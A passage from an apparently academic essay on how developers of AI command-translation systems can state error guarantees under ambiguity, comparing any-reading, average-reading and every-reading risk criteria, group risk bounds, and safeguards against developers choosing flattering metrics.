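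7. *The level, and what it is an average over.* The usual bound holds on average over calibration sets. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes a stricter kind, which holds with high probability for the particular calibration set that the builder drew. For a system that accepts everything, 7 errors in 100 independent instructions support a limit of about 13 percent with 95 percent confidence, compared with 7.9 percent for the average kind.

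With these details, and a budget of 8 percent chosen in advance, the claim that 95 percent of translations are correct becomes:

> When a day-shift supervisor at this warehouse types a command, the probability that the system accepts a formula that fits no valid reading is at most 8 percent. A reading is valid if at least three of five trained annotators call it reasonable. The annotators see the command, but not its author or the system's output. This probability is over all commands, including any the system declines. The system asks no questions. The 8 percent bound holds on average over possible calibration sets of 100 commands.

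The developer should add how often the system accepts a formula and the error rates by the other criteria. An advertisement has no room for all this, but the developer could still say there that at most 8 percent of commands lead to a formula that fits no reasonable reading. This is less impressive than "95 percent correct" but clearer to the buyer.

### Choosing a guarantee by what is at stake

If users can see which reading the system chose and easily switch to the other, the any-reading risk is a sensible target. In the test set, 7 of the 100 users get a formula that fits no reading and have to start again. On average, another 7.8 get a legitimate reading they didn't mean and only have to pick the other one. A stricter criterion would make the system withhold formulas to spare users this minor correction.

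Tasks can look more reversible than they are. Xu and colleagues describe an influential economic study that linked high public debt to slow growth. It averaged growth within each country first and then across countries, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as a country with many. With corrected data and equal weight for each year, average growth in high-debt countries was 2.2 percent a year instead of −0.1 percent. Anyone can rerun such a query in seconds, but that doesn't undo what a government has already done based on the result. The average-reading risk is the better target when the system doesn't display its reading or users act on answers without checking. In those cases, the any-reading risk leaves out errors that matter, including those from a system that picks whichever reading is easiest.

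Comparing expected losses supports the every-reading standard for hazardous tasks. Suppose that stopping has a loss of 1 and violating the user's intention has a loss of H. If the robot acts against a reading with plausibility p, the expected loss is pH, so stopping is better whenever p is above 1/H. If H is 10, only readings with a plausibility above 10 percent justify stopping. If H is 1,000, a reading that one user in 500 intends is enough, and no ordinary panel of annotators can measure a share that small. The builder therefore can't safely discard a valid reading because its estimated plausibility is low, so the robot should satisfy every valid reading, or ask or stop if it can't.

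This argument applies to behaviour, not formulas, and it assumes that stopping is safe. A robot that halts in front of a moving forklift may do more harm than one that guesses, so for such tasks the builder has to weigh the danger of stopping against the danger of guessing wrong. Daheim and Gurevych point out that a decision rule optimal for one measure of value need not be optimal for another, so the comparison has to use the actual harms.

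A service with many users usually can't satisfy every reading, and its operator cares how often users overall get what they meant. The average-reading risk measures this if the weights come from the service's own users. A low average can still hide a minority whom the system always fails, so the operator should also bound the risk within each group.

Some groups will be too small for a bound of their own. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proposes controlling an average of the groups' risks instead. Suppose a service has a risk of 2 percent for nine tenths of its users and 40 percent for the rest. The risk over all users is only 5.8 percent, but the equal-weight average of the two groups is 21 percent. Bounding this average protects each group less as the number of groups grows. With two groups, a 5 percent bound keeps each group's risk to at most 10 percent, but with ten groups,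 one could have a risk of 50 percent.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* offers a diagnostic for checking whether an average is the right approach. It tests whether annotators behave as if they share one truth and sometimes miss it, or as if they differ in stable ways. In the first case, the operator can combine their answers into one label. In the second, the service may do better to learn how each user speaks, which would reduce the errors themselves.

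### Does this make correctness relative?

"Correct" still has a definite meaning even though a formula can now be correct by one criterion and wrong by another. Nobody can answer "Is the local formula correct for the A/B/C instruction?" until someone names a reading, but then the answer is not a matter of opinion, and a solver can often compute it. Lewis treats ambiguous sentences the same way. He holds that, strictly speaking, such a sentence is neither true nor false, but each of its disambiguations is true or false without qualification.

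The error rates are equally definite. Anyone who accepts the list of readings and the weights will calculate 14.8 percent from the 100 outputs. Ambiguity also doesn't excuse all of the translator's mistakes. Seven of its formulas fit no valid reading, so they count as errors under the any-reading, average-reading and every-reading criteria.

The choice of a standard is still a judgement, and people can reasonably disagree about it. It was also a judgement when the dataset listed one formula for each instruction, because whoever wrote the formula had picked a reading. Stutz and colleagues argue that their method makes no more assumptions than calibration on majority votes does, but states the ones about how labels were collected. A supervisor who reads that the annotators accepted the local reading can object that nobody at her site would mean it, which she couldn't do if she saw only a percentage.

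### Can developers pick the flattering number?

The developer in the example could report 93 percent accuracy by the any-reading criterion and omit the 76 percent by the every-reading criterion. The choice of criterion can also reverse a comparison between products. In the earlier table, the translator that always follows the second reading has a lower any-reading risk than the mixed one (4 percent versus 7 percent) but a higher average-reading risk (16 percent versus 14.8 percent). Guerdan and colleagues prove that, for systems that rate AI outputs, two performance measures will rank some pair of systems in opposite orders unless one measure always rises with the other.

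In their toxicity data, the choice of AI rater depended on the direction in which the distance between human and AI ratings was measured. Measuring in one direction selected Claude Sonnet 3.5, which made the same decisions as people on 61 percent of comments. Measuring in the opposite direction selected Mistral Small, which did so on 6 percent. These figures assume that nobody who declined to call a comment toxic would also have accepted that label. If 30 percent of those people would have accepted it, Mistral Small agrees with people on 84 percent of comments and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 55 percent.

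Developers who make vague claims already have this freedom, and buyers can't see when they use it. A complete statement at least shows buyers which choice the developer made. Developers can go further by publishing all four error rates, which takes almost no extra work because all four are calculated from the same outputs, readings and weights.

A developer who has seen the outputs could still tamper with the list of readings by declaring the formulas in the seven failures valid. The any-reading risk would fall from 7 percent to zero, while the every-reading risk would stay at 24 percent, so it wouldn't reveal the tampering. The annotators therefore have to finish the list before they see any outputs. If they don't know where the translator failed, a generous list has a drawback, because each extra reading on an instruction the translator got right raises the every-reading risk.

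Some researchers already make such choices before they see results. In Xu and colleagues' study, two of the researchers reviewed the test requests before seeing any model's answers. Wang and colleagues fixed their procedure for splitting the data and their rule for calling a result borderline before they inspected either side of a comparison. A developer could likewise publish the criterion, the risk budget and the annotators' instructions before the test. Better still, the buyer could choose the criterion, since the buyer knows what is in region A.
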